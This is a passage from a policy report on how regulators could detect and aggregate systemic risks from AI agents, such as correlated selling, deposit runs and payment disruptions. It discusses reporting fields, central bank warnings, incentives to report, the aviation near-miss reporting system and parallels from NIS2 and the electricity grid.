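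Grouping by supplier would have missed it, since no supplier's clients can sell more than €250 million in total. A grouping by model would have left out the pension fund, which uses a different model but responds to the same news. The trigger and the speed are therefore at least as important as the model and supplier names, but they are the two fields least likely to appear in a register of contracts.

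They are also the hardest to fill in. A fixed rule has a known trigger, but a language model may respond to news that nobody thought of. The deployer would have to test a copy of its agent on a range of invented events and report which ones made it sell. The authority would need to treat the €320 million as a rough upper estimate, because some agents may wait and some buyers may appear. It could then ask those five firms for details instead of every firm in the country.

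Supervisors are already interested in the authority field. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee wants firms to be able to tell which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A firm that records this for each transaction can fill in that field with little extra work.

### What the authorities conclude now

The Financial Policy Committee published its latest judgement on 26 November 2026. Business Quarter reports that the Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, but wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The Committee also recognises that, even when each agent does what its owner intended, agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, which is a kind of harm the incident rules leave out.

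The Committee has become more worried about the wider system. The Bank of England writes that recent incidents have illustrated the difficulty of controlling both individual agents and groups of them, and that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms. A separate concern is that the financing of the AI boom has become complex, circular and opaque, which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another. An authority that monitored only how agents behave could miss a crisis that began with the debts of the companies that supply them.

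Other central bankers raised similar concerns that month. On 16 November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that agents could speed up deposit runs, and cited traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. The European Central Bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, pointed to cyber threats and the concentration of technology providers, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). A December 2025 report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board had also listed AI's speed, the similarity of models and the concentration of suppliers among the features that could amplify systemic risk.

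These bodies broadly agree about how harm could spread but have much less information about how likely it is. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same research and meet regularly. The best British figures on agents' autonomy come from a voluntary survey that the Bank of England and the FCA have run four times since 2019, and firms can replace a model several times between surveys.

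The authorities also doubt that existing rules are enough. Milliken and Seers reported for Reuters that Breeden said in June, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," and that she thought having a person check every action was unlikely to be realistic. In July the Bank of England set up a forum where regulators, the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and firms with access to advanced models share information, according to Business Quarter. The forum deals with cybersecurity, but it is an example of firms and authorities exchanging findings about AI before an incident, and its members could agree to discuss agents' collective behaviour there too.

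A published stability report can describe a danger only in general terms. If the Committee wrote that agents could empty a named bank in an hour, worried customers might rush to withdraw their money. The details have to go in confidential reports, while the Committee uses the public version to warn other firms to look for the same weakness. Because the published reports come out twice a year, an authority that learns of an urgent problem would need to contact the affected firms directly.

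### Getting firms to report

Firms may keep a finding to themselves because a competitor might learn how their agents work, a court might use the finding against them, or a supervisor might penalise them. They also dislike paperwork, which regulators have been trying to reduce. Under the *PS26/2* rules, about 90% of the firms that only the FCA supervises file a lighter "standard" report, according to the briefing *FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*. The Stack reports that the PRA exempted credit unions with assets below £50 million from supplier reports and cut the number of fields in the reports for larger companies.

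Adding six fields for every agent would go against this trend. A reasonable compromise would be to require them only for agents that can move money, place orders or control equipment above a modest size, and to let firms reuse answers from their own assessments. Most firms would then not have to fill in the fields, because few yet give agents such authority.

An authority can also estimate how many affected firms don't report by comparing two lists. Suppose 30 firms report trouble with a model, and a vendor's records show complaints from 40 firms, 12 of which also reported. The reports cover 12/40, or 30%, of the firms in the vendor's records. If they cover the same share of all affected firms, the total number affected is 30/0.3 = 100. Large firms are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too low, but it is still much better than assuming that only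 30 firms were affected.

Public databases of AI incidents can't fill the gap. The OECD's incident monitor includes hazards that have not yet caused harm, but it relies on news stories, so an authority searching it for early signs of trouble may find its own warnings. One entry, *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026), records that the Bank of England is testing for herding and cyber risks and that no harm has occurred. Another records the Bank's warning about debt in the AI sector.

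Aviation has a better-tested way to collect warnings. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

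The US government then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report a near miss, an event that could have caused an accident but did not. Three features encourage them to do so:

1. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receives the reports instead of the aviation regulator.
2. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned.
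3. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but gets no protection for crimes or accidents.

People have sent in more than two million reports, so this design clearly overcomes much of the reluctance to report. It is harder to say how many lives the design has saved, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Nor can anyone tell from the reports how often a problem occurs, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

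In the savings platform's case, as in United's, one firm discovers a danger that others share. A neutral body could collect such findings from deployers, remove the names and tell other firms what to look for. Unlike NASA, it would have to preserve the identity of the model, supplier and bank so that the authority could add up the findings. It could do this by replacing each name with a code that only the authority can read.

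Firms may report less eagerly than pilots, because a pilot who reports a confusing instruction helps protect their own life, while a deployer's report mainly protects outsiders. Protection from penalties also gives little incentive to a firm that has broken no rule, as with the platform. Voluntary reporting would therefore probably work well for mistakes that firms themselves want to understand, such as agents misreading one another's messages. When agents profit their owner while endangering others, authorities would need to require reports and protect firms that report honestly.

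### Outside finance

Most other industries have nobody who adds up findings in this way. Electricity comes closest, because grid operators have to watch the whole network to keep supply and demand equal. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup power almost at once. This protected their equipment, as designed, but the grid suddenly had far too much power. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, investigated and published a review so that operators elsewhere could prepare for similar events.

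Each data centre had made a sensible choice about its own equipment, and only a body that could see the whole grid could explain what happened. But NERC's review came after the event, and NERC is responsible for the physical network. It would be less able to notice that several suppliers' car-charging agents run on the same model.

In other sectors, the nearest EU equivalent is NIS2, a cybersecurity law that covers energy, transport, health, water and many other industries, including large food wholesalers. A firm must give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Significant incidents include those that could cause considerable damage to other people or companies, which is a wider test than DORA's main thresholds. In countries that have put NIS2 into national law, the food wholesaler whose payment agent stopped for three days might well have had to report it because of the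 harm to its suppliers. Firms can also report near misses voluntarily.

National cybersecurity teams receive these reports, and the EU's cybersecurity agency gets anonymised summaries every three months. The teams are good at recognising an attack that reaches several companies, but they aren't responsible for the stability of the food trade and can't find out whether 200 wholesalers' suppliers can pay their staff on Wednesday. A central bank might eventually notice hundreds of small food companies asking for overdrafts in the same week, but by then the dairy would already have missed payroll.
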